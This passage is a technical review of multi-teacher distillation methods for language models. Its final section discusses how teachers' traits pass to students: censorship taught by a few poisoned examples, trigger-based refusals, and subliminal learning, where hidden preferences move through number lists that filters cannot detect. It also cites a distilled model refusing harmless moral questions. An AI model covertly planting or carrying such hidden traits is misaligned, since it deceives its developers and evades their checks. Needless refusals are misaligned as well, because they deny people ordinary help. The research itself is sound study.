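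Jin, Shao and colleagues (2026) choose among several teachers in *Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, whereas QR-Distill has only one. They took an existing method that trains a student on every teacher's explanation of a question, and found that adding more teachers eventually lowered the student's accuracy. They attribute this to conflicts between the explanations. The added teachers may also have been worse, since two of the four in their main experiment averaged about 50% and the other two more than 65%.

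To address this, they reduce the explanations for each question to one, a step they call knowledge purification. They tried five ways of doing this on multiple-choice questions in general knowledge and biomedicine. The table gives the average accuracy of their largest student, a FLAN-T5 model with 783 million parameters.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only, no explanations | 63.2 |
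| Every teacher's explanation | 62.5 |
| A large model merges the explanations into one | 63.3 |
| Ranking of teachers, based on similar past questions | 64.5 |
| Text classifier that reads the question and picks a teacher | 66.4 |
| Router that matches the question to a learned profile of each teacher | 67.2 |
| Selector trained by reinforcement learning on the student's loss | 67.6 |

Picking one teacher's explanation worked better than merging all the teachers' explanations, which barely beat using none. The reinforcement-learning selector beat the best router by only 0.4 points, and Jin and colleagues note that it is slower and doesn't transfer to other students. The three other selection methods use only the question, so they can choose a teacher before any teacher has written an explanation. When teachers are expensive, this is an advantage over the rank-surprisal ratio, which can only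 score finished traces.

These students are tiny by current standards, and their explanations are short. Nobody seems to have tested whether a question-based router beats the ratio on long reasoning traces.

### The order of steps and the cost of scoring

Yang and colleagues timed four ways of scoring 5,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 on NVIDIA H200 GPUs, with Llama-3.1-8B as the student. The last column scales their figures up to the full pool of 165,000 traces.

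| Score | GPU-hours for 5,000 traces | GPU-hours for 165,000 traces |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-surprisal ratio | 1 | 33 |
| Size of the training gradient | 6 | 198 |
| Rating by a model judge | 12 | 396 |
| Estimated influence on test performance | 32 | 1,056 |

R1's traces are longer than average, so a mixed pool would take somewhat less compute to score. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter student on 5,000 traces took about seven hours on eight GPUs, or 56 GPU-hours. Scoring a full pool by the ratio therefore takes less compute than one training run, but scoring it with a judge takes as much compute as seven runs.

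For 5,000 problems and four teachers, the work could go in this order:

1. Score 200 traces from each candidate teacher, which takes a few minutes per teacher. Use the ratios to decide which teachers to try first in a pilot, and don't reject a strong teacher on its ratio alone.
2. Sample four traces per problem from each of the four chosen teachers, for 80,000 in all.
3. Apply the answer filter and remove truncated or repetitive traces. Doing this before scoring saves computing, and the ratio won't catch the errors later. If 80% of the traces pass, 64,000 remain.
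4. Run the untrained student once over each remaining trace, in the same format as in training. Record the surprisal and rank of the response tokens only, and stop counting ranks at 100. This takes about 13 GPU-hours.
5. Compare ratios only between traces for the same problem, and keep the lowest. With many candidates per problem, picking at random from the lowest fifth may be safer, as it was for Hu and colleagues' score.
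6. Check how much of the selected set each teacher wrote and how long the traces are. If one teacher supplies three-quarters of them, its own traces may do just as well.
7. Train one student on the selected set and two more on control sets of the same size. A set written entirely by the best teacher shows whether the pool was worth building. A random set with the same share from each teacher shows whether choosing individual traces added anything. For a 7-billion-parameter student, the three runs cost about 168 GPU-hours, or 13 times as much as the scoring.

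## Combining teachers by merging, joint writing or scoring

Selecting one trace per problem discards the other teachers' traces for that problem. A developer who wants to use every teacher can average copies of the student trained on different teachers' traces, have the teachers write each trace together, give each teacher's traces a different weight in training, or have the teachers score the student's own text. All four take more work than union training, and they need different kinds of access to the teachers.

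### Averaging copies of the student

Shen and colleagues call their method Merge-of-Thought. It needs only written traces, so the teachers can come from any model family. With four teachers, it works like this:

1. Make four copies of the student, one per teacher.
2. Train each copy for 50 steps on its own teacher's correct traces.
3. Average the four copies, parameter by parameter.
4. Make four new copies of the averaged model and repeat, for five rounds in all.

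If $\theta^{(t,k)}$ stands for the parameters of the copy trained on teacher $k$ in round $t$, the merged student is

$$\theta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta^{(t,k)}$$

The table gives average scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for the same students and problems that Shen and colleagues used to test union training.

| Student | Before training | Merged, BOBA problems | Merged, S1K problems | Lead over union (BOBA, S1K) |
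|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 71.46 | 74.48 | 74.59 | 2.0, 1.4 |
| 14B | 74.59 | 78.13 | 78.65 | 2.2, 2.4 |
| 30B | 75.77 | 80.63 | 79.17 | 4.0, 2.7 |

The merged student also beat the best single-teacher student in all six cases, by one to three points. One AIME problem is worth 1.7 points here, so each lead is small, but chance is unlikely to explain all six.

Merging used four times as much training, though. Four copies each trained for 50 steps in each of five rounds, for a total of 1,000 steps, compared with 250 for union training. After 200 steps in total, which is one round of merging, both methods averaged 74.4 over the six cases. Merging pulled ahead only in later rounds. Longer union training might not have closed the gap, since its average barely moved between step 100 (74.5) and step 250 (74.8).

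The reported scores also come from whichever round did best on the AIME itself. In the final round, the merged students averaged 76.4, which reduces their lead over union from 2.4 points to 1.6. The 8B student trained on BOBA fell from 74.48 after the fourth round to 71.67 after the fifth, almost back to its starting score. A developer would need separate test problems to decide when to stop.

Some of the benefit may come from averaging itself, regardless of which teachers are used. Training all four copies on different samples from QwQ-32B would test this, but Shen and colleagues report no such run. DeepSeek-R1 made every student worse when it was the only teacher, yet when they left it out of the merge, the merged students scored 0.2 to 0.6 points lower. This difference is too small to show that R1 helped, but it suggests that merging can include a badly matched teacher without much harm.

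Merging is most attractive when a developer has traces from several teachers for the same problems, doesn't know which teacher suits the student, and has the resources for the extra training. It looks more useful for strong students, which gained little or nothing from union training.

### Whether averaging removes quirks

Shen and colleagues argue that averaging keeps what the teachers agree on and filters out their individual quirks. The arithmetic partly supports this, since averaging shrinks a change made by only one copy but doesn't remove it. If all four copies raise a parameter by 0.08, the average also rises by 0.08, whereas if only one does, the average rises by 0.02.

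But the method has five rounds, and each teacher pulls its copy in the same direction every time. Suppose one teacher has a quirk that the others' traces neither share nor oppose, and 50 steps of training move its copy 80% of the way to acquiring it. Averaging the four copies reduces this to 20%. Each later round covers 20% of the remaining distance, so after five rounds the student is 67% of the way there. If the other three copies moved away from the quirk just as strongly, the student would settle at about 25%, the teacher's share of the pool. Real training isn't this linear, but the example shows why repeated averaging can dilute a quirk without removing it. The student would acquire almost all of a quirk that most of the teachers share, and three of these four teachers were Qwen models.

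To test the claim, the researchers blended the trained 8B student with the original model in varying proportions. AIME 2024 scores changed more smoothly for the merged student than for the union-trained one, which they take as a sign that merging had resolved conflicts between the teachers. They also found that merging did less damage to other abilities. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the 30B student trained on BOBA scored 83.8 before training, 80.4 after learning from its best single teacher and 83.5 after merging. These results all measure ability and don't show whether the student took over a teacher's opinions, preferences or manner, so the claim about quirks remains untested for inherited values.

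### Writing one trace together

Merging leaves every teacher's trace as it was. Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Stepwise Multi-Teacher Decoding*, instead have the teachers build a new trace between them. Their method, CoRD, works on problems with known answers:

1. A prompt makes each teacher divide its reasoning under step headings, so that one teacher's step is comparable to another's.
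2. Each of three teachers reads the text so far and proposes the next step.
3. A scoring model reads the text with each proposal added and rates how well it predicts the known answer.
4. The program keeps the four best partial traces. Each of these gets three new proposals, which makes 12 candidates at the next step.
5. When the reasoning is complete, the teacher whose step came last writes the final answer.

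If the known answer has tokens $a_1, \dots, a_M$, the score of a partial trace is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

$$S = \left(\prod_{m=1}^{M} p(a_m \mid \text{trace so far}, a_{<m})\right)^{1/M}$$

In the earlier counting problem, suppose the solution so far subtracts the even numbers and the multiples of 5. One teacher's next step adds back the multiples of 10, and another's stops at 301. After the first step, the scoring model might give the three digits of 400 probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95, for a score of 0.93. After the second, it might give them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, for a score of 0.33.

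Yun and colleagues compared this with using the same score to pick the best finished trace, and with having GPT-5-mini merge the teachers' finished traces into one. They tried each method with a mix of three teachers (QwQ-32B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1) and with QwQ-32B alone, sampled at three temperatures. The students were Qwen models already distilled from R1, and the largest was also one of the three teachers in the mix. All the students trained on traces for the same 817 problems.

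| Method | Teachers | Correct answers in data | 7B, AIME 2024 | 14B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 51.3 | 68.1 | 71.6 | 53.8 |
| Choosing whole traces | QwQ only | 77.4% | 55.8 | 72.5 | 74.2 | 62.7 |
| | Mixed | 84.8% | 56.6 | 68.1 | 75.0 | 62.1 |
| Merging finished traces | QwQ only | 88.6% | 7.9 | 7.1 | 11.9 | 6.9 |
| | Mixed | 91.2% | 8.3 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 9.0 |
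| CoRD | QwQ only | 90.0% | 58.5 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 64.4 |
| | Mixed | 93.1% | 60.8 | 74.8 | 79.6 | 70.2 |

Merging finished traces badly hurt the student, and filtering for correct answers would not have caught the problem. More than nine in ten of the mixed-teacher traces had correct answers, yet the 32B student's score fell from 71.6 to 12.7. GPT-5-mini had to merge almost 30,000 tokens of reasoning into one trace, and it tended to write a short summary. Merging with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, raised the share of correct answers to 96.2%, but the student still scored only 17.3. The student could still solve 72.3% of the easier MATH500 problems, so its output wasn't just broken. It had probably learned to skip the long working that AIME problems need.

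CoRD's results are the best evidence so far that using several teachers can help more than taking more samples from the best one. QwQ was the best of the three teachers when each worked alone, but replacing two of its three proposals with other teachers' proposals raised the 32B student's scores by 3.8 and 5.8 points. Those gains amount to only one or two problems in each year's set, but the 7B and 14B students and a Llama student also scored higher with mixed teachers on both years' problems.

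Mixing teachers didn't help consistently when the program chose whole traces. Mixing lowered the 14B student's AIME 2024 score by 4.4 points and the Llama student's by 7.2. One explanation is that the teachers are good at different stages of a trace. CoRD took steps mostly from QwQ and the R1-distilled model in the first 40%, and increasingly from Phi-4 towards the end. Phi-4 was the worst teacher for most students in Yang and colleagues' study, where it had to write the whole trace.

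The gain also doesn't seem to come from extra computing. Choosing from twice as many whole traces took longer than CoRD (337 seconds per problem on four H200 GPUs, compared with 289), but the resulting 32B student scored lower on AIME 2024 (74.6, compared with 79.6). Joint writing still takes a lot of computing. At CoRD's speed, generating traces for 5,000 problems would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, compared with about 56 to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter student on those traces.

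CoRD's results depend heavily on which model does the scoring. The main experiments used QwQ. With the R1-distilled model instead, the 32B student scored 68.5, lower than before training. Like an answer filter, the scoring favors reasoning that reaches the known answer, even if the reasoning is invalid.

Yun and colleagues did not test union training. In their closest test, they picked a whole trace at random for each problem, and the 32B student trained on those traces scored 69.0 on AIME 2024. Joint writing is a better choice than union training for a small set of hard problems with reliable answers, if the developer can run all the teachers at the same time. It needs known answers to score against, and the compute would be hard to justify for hundreds of thousands of problems.

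### Giving each teacher's traces a weight

In union training, every trace counts equally per token. Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts*, propose COMPACT, which gives each teacher's trace a weight and recalculates it as the student learns. For each question, the current student reads every teacher's trace, and the method computes three numbers:

- **Information gain:** how much the trace raises the student's probability of the correct answer as it reads. Rises at words such as "therefore" count for more.
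- **Consensus:** how closely the student's internal representation of the trace resembles its representations of the other teachers' traces.
- **Difficulty:** the trace's average surprisal.

After putting each number on a common scale across the teachers, the method combines them into a compatibility score $c_k$ and turns the scores into weights:

$$c_k = \beta_1 G_k + \beta_2 C_k - \beta_3 D_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{c_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\tau}}, \qquad L = \sum_k \alpha_k L_k$$

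Here $G_k$, $C_k$ and $D_k$ are the gain, consensus and difficulty of teacher $k$'s trace, the $\beta$ values set their importance, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest-scoring teacher. With $\tau = 1$, four teachers with scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1.5 get weights of 0.49, 0.29, 0.18 and 0.04.

$L_k$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on teacher $k$'s trace plus a term that encourages the student to reach the same answer whichever trace it has read. Multiplying a loss by 0.49 also multiplies its gradient by 0.49, so a trace with a higher weight changes the student more. This is union training with adjustable weights, or a softer version of selecting one trace per problem, although Cui and colleagues present it as an alternative to averaging parameters.

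Three students were trained on traces from QwQ-32B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table compares COMPACT with Merge-of-Thought. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

| Student | Test | Before training | Merge-of-Thought | COMPACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 82.7 |
| | GPQA | 30.3 | 37.9 | 46.4 |
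| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 46.0 | 50.8 | 53.6 |
| | GPQA | 21.7 | 23.7 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH500 | 50.4 | 54.0 | 56.2 |
| | GPQA | 24.8 | 28.7 | 35.3 |

COMPACT beat Merge-of-Thought in every row of the results table. But an older method, which learns from several teachers' reviews of the student's mistakes, beat COMPACT on MATH500 with the 1.5B student, scoring 58.1, despite the paper's claim that COMPACT consistently led on mathematics. Cui and colleagues trained each rival method in its original settings, so differences in training set-up could explain some of the gaps.

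Removing information gain from the method lowered the 1.5B student's scores on the non-mathematical tests by an average of 9.7% and shifted the weights towards the two teachers that don't specialise in long reasoning. Their text is easier to predict, so this looks like the same problem as selecting traces by lowest surprisal. Removing consensus lowered the mathematics scores by 4.6% and made results less stable.

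Weighting traces by consensus, however, lowers the weight of a solution that only one teacher finds, even when it is the only sound one, because its trace resembles the others least. It also raises the weight of mistakes that several teachers share.

Cui and colleagues also found more problems with parameter averaging than Shen and colleagues did in their own tests. In a fine-grained evaluation, averaging improved logical correctness and completeness but lowered factual accuracy and the robustness of the student's logic. This is evidence against the idea that averaging reliably filters out noise.

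Weighting makes the most sense when the developer already has every teacher's traces for the same problems and the teachers differ a lot in quality. A simple average of the teachers did worse than the full method for the 1.5B student, which supports weighting teachers over treating them equally. When one teacher is clearly best in a pilot, training on that teacher's traces alone is simpler.

### Scoring what the student writes

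On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The student writes, and the teachers only score. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the usual version with several teachers:

1. Fine-tune a model on a broad mix of data.
2. Make copies of it and train each by reinforcement learning in one subject. These specialists become the teachers.
3. Give the original fine-tuned model, now the student, a problem from one of the subjects and let it write a full answer.
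4. Have that subject's teacher read the answer and report the probabilities it would have given at each position.
5. Adjust the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

For an answer $y$ written by the student, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \sum_v p_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(v)}{p_T(v)}\right]$$

The inner sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and both the student's probability $p_\theta$ and the teacher's $p_T$ depend on the problem and the student's text so far. A cheaper version looks only at the token the student actually wrote and rewards it by

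$$A_t = \log p_T(y_t) - \log p_\theta(y_t)$$

Say the student wrote "Wait" with probability 0.10. If the teacher would have given it 0.40, the reward is 1.39 and training makes the word more likely there, but if the teacher would have given it 0.01, the reward is −2.30 and training makes it less likely. Because the student is trained on text it wrote itself, it gets feedback on how to continue after its own mistakes, which fine-tuning on teachers' traces can't provide.

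*MOPD-Router* (2026) lists several recent releases that use this method: MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2. The paper notes that most implementations pick the teacher by the problem's subject label. DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers, and Kimi K3 had nine, divided by subject and reasoning effort.

Ma and colleagues compared the method with several alternatives on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. For each subject, they set the starting model's score to 0% and the specialist's to 100%, then averaged the results over the three subjects.

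| Way of combining the specialists' skills | Share of the specialists' gain |
|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all subjects together | 88% |
| Adding the specialists' parameter changes together | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' written answers | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one subject after another | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 33% |

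Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers is union training with the subjects divided among the teachers. It fell short of on-policy distillation almost entirely in software engineering, where it solved 45.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with 50.4% for on-policy distillation. The two methods were about a point apart in mathematics, and union training was slightly better at following instructions. Software tasks involve many actions in sequence, so learning to recover from its own mistakes may help a model more there.

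Plain averaging recovered only a third of the gain, as expected from dilution when three specialists have each changed different things. Merge-of-Thought avoids much of this dilution because its copies all learn the same problems.

Scoring is faster than writing because a teacher can process the student's finished answer in one pass while the student works on others. Ma and colleagues found that the teachers added almost no time to training. Preparing the specialist teachers beforehand by reinforcement learning takes more work than the scoring.

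On-policy distillation is hard to use with teachers from several families because it compares token probabilities, so student and teacher normally need the same vocabulary. Ma and colleagues also found that training was stable only when the teachers started from the same model as the student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant for specialists trained from different starting models. It measures how training changed each teacher's raw token scores and adds that change to the student's own starting scores, but it still requires matching vocabularies. Union training remains simpler for combining teachers such as Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. On-policy distillation is better when the specialists were made from the student's own starting model.

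### Short answers that hardly count

Even with the right teacher for every problem, a student can learn some subjects much better than others. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with specialist teachers in mathematics, code and instruction following. Standard on-policy distillation recovered only 35.6% of the specialists' gain, and instruction following fared worst.

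The researchers first checked whether the teachers disagreed. They had all three teachers score the same student text and measured the gap between the highest and lowest log-probability for each token. The average gap was 0.126, which means the highest probability was about 1.13 times the lowest. Only 0.62% of tokens had a gap above 1, which is a ratio above about 2.7. Leaving out the tokens the teachers disagreed on most during training lowered the student's overall score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, so disagreement didn't seem to be the main problem.

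Length was a bigger one. Instruction-following problems made up 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens in training, because their answers averaged 409 tokens and the others about 10,500. The loss counts tokens, so the student learned almost entirely from mathematics and code. Gao and colleagues made three changes:

- They weighted the loss so that each subject had an equal share, which meant multiplying each instruction-following token by about 33.
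- They then moved weight towards the subjects in which the student was still furthest from its teacher.
- They recalculated the student's probabilities before each update, because several updates reused the same batch of answers and the old probabilities went out of date.

The full method recovered 83.4% of the gain. Some of that improvement came from a change in batch settings, since standard distillation with the new settings recovered about 54%. The fairer comparison is therefore 54% against 83%, which is still a large difference. Counting the tokens from each subject is a sensible check before union training too.

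### Conflicting updates

Two months later, in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead treated conflict between the subjects' updates as the central problem. A Qwen3-4B student learned mathematics and code together without trouble. Training with the medical teacher alone raised its average medical score from 41.0 to 47.9, but combining medicine with either mathematics or code eliminated that gain.

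| Subjects trained together | Standard distillation | With Gao and colleagues' balancing | With Tian, Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and mathematics | 39.5 | about 44.5 | 48.2 |
| Medicine and code | 40.8 | 47.3 | 47.8 |
| All three | 41.0 | 38.8 | 48.5 |

Balancing recovered most of the loss with code and about half of it with mathematics, but made results worse with all three subjects. It also didn't help a smaller student with 1.7 billion parameters.

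In Tian, Liu and colleagues' own method, a second teacher scores the same text. The method strengthens the update to a token's probability when both teachers would move it in the same direction, and weakens the update when they would move it in opposite directions. It then removes part of any update that would move the student away from the second teacher. This requires extra scoring and gradient calculations at every step.

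They also found that the teachers' updates conflicted more often when the teachers disagreed more. They sorted batches of answers into five groups by level of disagreement. The share of batches in which the two teachers' gradients pointed in opposing directions rose from 24% in the lowest group to 40% in the highest for mathematics, and from 46% to 76% for medicine.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Gao and colleagues' teachers all came from the same fine-tuned model, so they may have been too similar to conflict. Tian, Liu and colleagues' medical teacher came from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, while their mathematics and code teachers were 4-billion-parameter models. It isn't clear whether the conflict came from medicine as a subject or from the teacher's different origin. Training a medical specialist from the student's own starting model would help separate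 the two. The October result is the more relevant warning for developers who want to combine less closely related teachers.

### Tool calls and a missing token

A student can pick up an unwanted habit even when its average loss looks good. Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, trained Qwen3.5-9B with two teachers, one specialising in calling external tools and the other in replying directly. The student called a tool in 14.2% of cases where it should have replied directly. A model fine-tuned on a mix of both kinds of example, the paper's nearest equivalent to union training, did so in 4.9%.

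Part of the cause was a common way of saving bandwidth, in which each teacher returned probabilities for only its 32 most likely tokens. For the direct-reply teacher, these tokens held 99.99% of the probability, but they included the token that opens a tool call on only 0.4% of prompts. On the other prompts, the loss did not directly correct the student when it gave that token too much probability. The tool teacher ranked the same token first on all of its own prompts, and training on them kept raising the token's probability in the student.

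This problem did not show up in the overall loss, because the gap between student and teacher, averaged over whole answers, was about the same for both teachers. The researchers found it only by checking the one token that determines whether the model calls a tool or replies.

They then added the missing token back wherever the direct-reply teacher had left it out:

| Training | Unneeded tool calls | Needed tool calls made |
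|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on mixed examples | 4.9% | 75.5% |
| On-policy, teacher's top 32 tokens | 14.2% | 91.5% |
| Same, with the missing token restored | 3.7% | 79.1% |
| Same, with the student's top 32 tokens added | 7.4% | 87.0% |

Restoring the token sharply reduced unneeded tool calls, while adding a different token of similar probability hardly changed them. This is good evidence that the omission was a cause. But the student also stopped making many calls it should have made. Restoring the token only at the start of the reply didn't work either, because the student began its tool calls later in the text.

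Adding the student's own 32 most likely tokens to the teacher's list gave a better balance but made each training step about 16% slower. A developer whose teachers can't supply probabilities for those extra tokens may prefer fine-tuning on mixed examples if an unneeded tool call could do damage, such as by sending an email or deleting a file. If missing a needed call is the worse mistake, on-policy distillation is the better choice even with the shorter list.

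## Values and quirks that pass from teacher to student

Besides methods and style, a student model may copy its teachers' names, the subjects they refuse to discuss, and how they weigh a risk to people against a deadline. Some of these traits are visible in the training text, where a person or a simple search can find them. Others pass through text about unrelated subjects, such as worked physics problems, so reading the text won't reveal them.

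### Phrases and names

A student's wording can reveal what data it was trained on. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each on responses from a different source, and then trained a classifier that told the copies' own responses apart with 98.9% accuracy. But resemblance alone is weak evidence of which model taught a student. In the same paper, a classifier trained without any outputs from Claude, Grok or Gemini tended to label those models' outputs as ChatGPT's.

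Some models also name the wrong developer when asked who made them. *Just Ask* (2026) reports this for 11 of 41 commercial and open models. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), an early attempt to measure distillation, treated such errors as a sign of copying, such as a Qwen model identifying itself as Claude. But Phi-4, which the paper describes as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, did not get the highest score on the paper's identity test. Models can also pick up another assistant's name from ordinary web pages.

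The evidence is better when the teacher is known. *R1dacted* (2025) quotes one of the Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the model introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 at the start of its reasoning and then refused to answer.

### Refusals

That refusal was unusual. *R1dacted* collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors, usually with a stock answer favourable to China, and tested all six of DeepSeek's distilled students on them. The students censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) did find refusals on politically sensitive subjects in the 70-billion-parameter student, often with the reasoning cut off as soon as it began. The two results are compatible, because an automated search for refusals can find them even when they are rare.

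The low rates probably reflect what was in the training data. *R1dacted* tested this by adding R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the result. With ten added answers, the student censored its answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30, it censored 95.5%. Adding ten copies of one fixed refusal sentence instead produced a rate of 98.5%. The student with 30 added answers scored 81.2 on MATH500, against 84.6 with none, and did no worse on AIME 2024 or GPQA, so these benchmarks would not have revealed the change.

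One percent of the data was therefore enough to teach a refusal. Mathematics and code traces will rarely contain refusals, but chat data may, and R1 generated much of the chat and safety data for Olmo 3. A developer can search for these refusals before training.

Refusals that depend on a rare trigger are less likely to pass from teacher to student. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that refused almost every request containing a secret trigger. Students trained on the teachers' written outputs inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on their token probabilities could inherit much more.

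A student whose behaviour changes after distillation hasn't necessarily inherited the change from its teacher. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that a model distilled from a reasoning teacher agreed with stereotypes on 10.5% of neutral prompts, compared with 4.9% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model. It also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5%. The teacher may have passed on these tendencies, but fine-tuning may also have damaged the student's earlier safety training. Telling these causes apart requires training students in the same way on different teachers' answers to the same questions.

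### A preference carried by numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data whose content has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe and repeat the main experiment:

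1. A system prompt, the standing instruction a model reads before each conversation, tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, such as 192, 437, 362.
3. A filter discards any reply that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers.
4. A fresh copy of the same model, without the owl prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask this student to name its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

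The student often names the teacher's preferred animal. The main control is a second student trained on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt, which shows whether training on numbers changes the answer by itself. Cloud and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers that preferred other animals, and found almost no effect for most target animals. The trait could also pass through code and through chains of thought, the kind of text a developer pools from several teachers.

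Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the number lists of a teacher that favoured pandas from the control lists, and it did barely better than guessing. Yet the effect on a student can be large. When a Qwen student's teacher favoured Donald Trump, 78% of the student's answers named Trump as the favourite politician, compared with 0.06% for the control student.

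What the student has learned is less clear. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that these teachers all like the thing in question, so the experiments can't show whether the student learns to like it or just to mention it. Students can also pick up a related trait. In Zhao and Zhong (2026), *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of saying "green" more than that of "emerald". Across their experiments, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75% of cases. Testing only for the teacher's exact preference could therefore miss much of what the student learned.

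### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights, and gave a theoretical reason. Suppose the teacher is the original model with its parameters changed by a small amount $\Delta$. The student starts as the original model and trains to match the teacher's outputs on some set of prompts. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The student's outputs then differ from the teacher's by about $J\Delta$. With squared error as the loss and a small learning rate $\eta$, one training step changes the student's parameters by

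$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher in parameter space, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher differs from the original model because it favors owls in its outputs, training the student to match the teacher's numbers can also make the student favor owls more.

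A model with two parameters, $u$ and $v$, shows how this works. Its tendency to write a certain number is $u + v$, and its tendency to name owls is $u$. The teacher has $u$ raised by 0.10, which raises both tendencies by 0.10. The student is trained only on the teacher's numbers. This training raises $u$ and $v$ by 0.05 each, until the student's tendency to write the number matches the teacher's, and so its tendency to name owls also rises by 0.05. In a student from another family, the tendency to name owls is $u - v$. The same training leaves that tendency unchanged, because the link between numbers and owls was specific to the first model.

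The theorem guarantees only the direction of the student's change, and only for a small step and a teacher close to the original model. It doesn't determine how much of any particular trait will pass, or rule out transfer between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo found such transfer in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026). They trained many small students on numbers generated by fine-tuned teachers and counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student.

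| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different families | 14% | 2.5 points |

All four shares are well above chance, so the effect doesn't require a shared starting point, though having one makes it much stronger. Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfer between different models often came after training long enough to damage the student's ability to write.

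Sharing a base model is a much narrower condition than belonging to the same family. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-7B are both Qwen models, but they differ in size, so they can't have started from the same weights. Developers who pool written traces will rarely meet the shared-base condition exactly, but those who use on-policy distillation often do, because they make the specialist teachers from the student's own starting model.

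### Where the signal sits

Schrodi and colleagues traced the number effect to divergence tokens, positions where teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens after the same text. Suppose an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher both continue "654, 823, 5". At most positions they agree, and the student learns nothing about owls from them. If one would write 7 next and the other 9, that digit is evidence of which teacher wrote the list. Such positions are rare, but excluding them from the training loss largely suppressed the transfer.

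This locates the signal without explaining how a few digits come to affect answers about animals. In June 2026, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offered an explanation based on activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. They ran the same model on the same prompts with and without the instruction to love an animal, and averaged the difference:

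$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\bigr]$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $x$ is a number prompt. The result is called a steering vector because adding it to the model's activations steers the model towards the trait.

Blank and colleagues found that training gave the student a vector very similar to $v_{\text{teacher}}$. When they removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference transferred, even though the teacher still had its prompt. When they added the vector and removed the prompt, the preference did transfer. Reversing the change in the finished student removed more than half of the trait. The vector also helped to predict which preferences would transfer. Preferences for four animals whose vectors couldn't make the model name them did not transfer.

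This also suggests why models from different families rarely pass traits to each other through numbers. A "love of cats" vector has some effects that follow from its meaning, such as more talk of cats, and others that are accidental and specific to one model, such as slightly more sevens. Adding OLMo's own trait vectors made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote under the same traits.

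They also argued that transfer requires an adaptive optimiser, a training algorithm that rescales each parameter's updates. But Tang and colleagues got transfer with plain gradient descent.

### Disputes over how general the effect is

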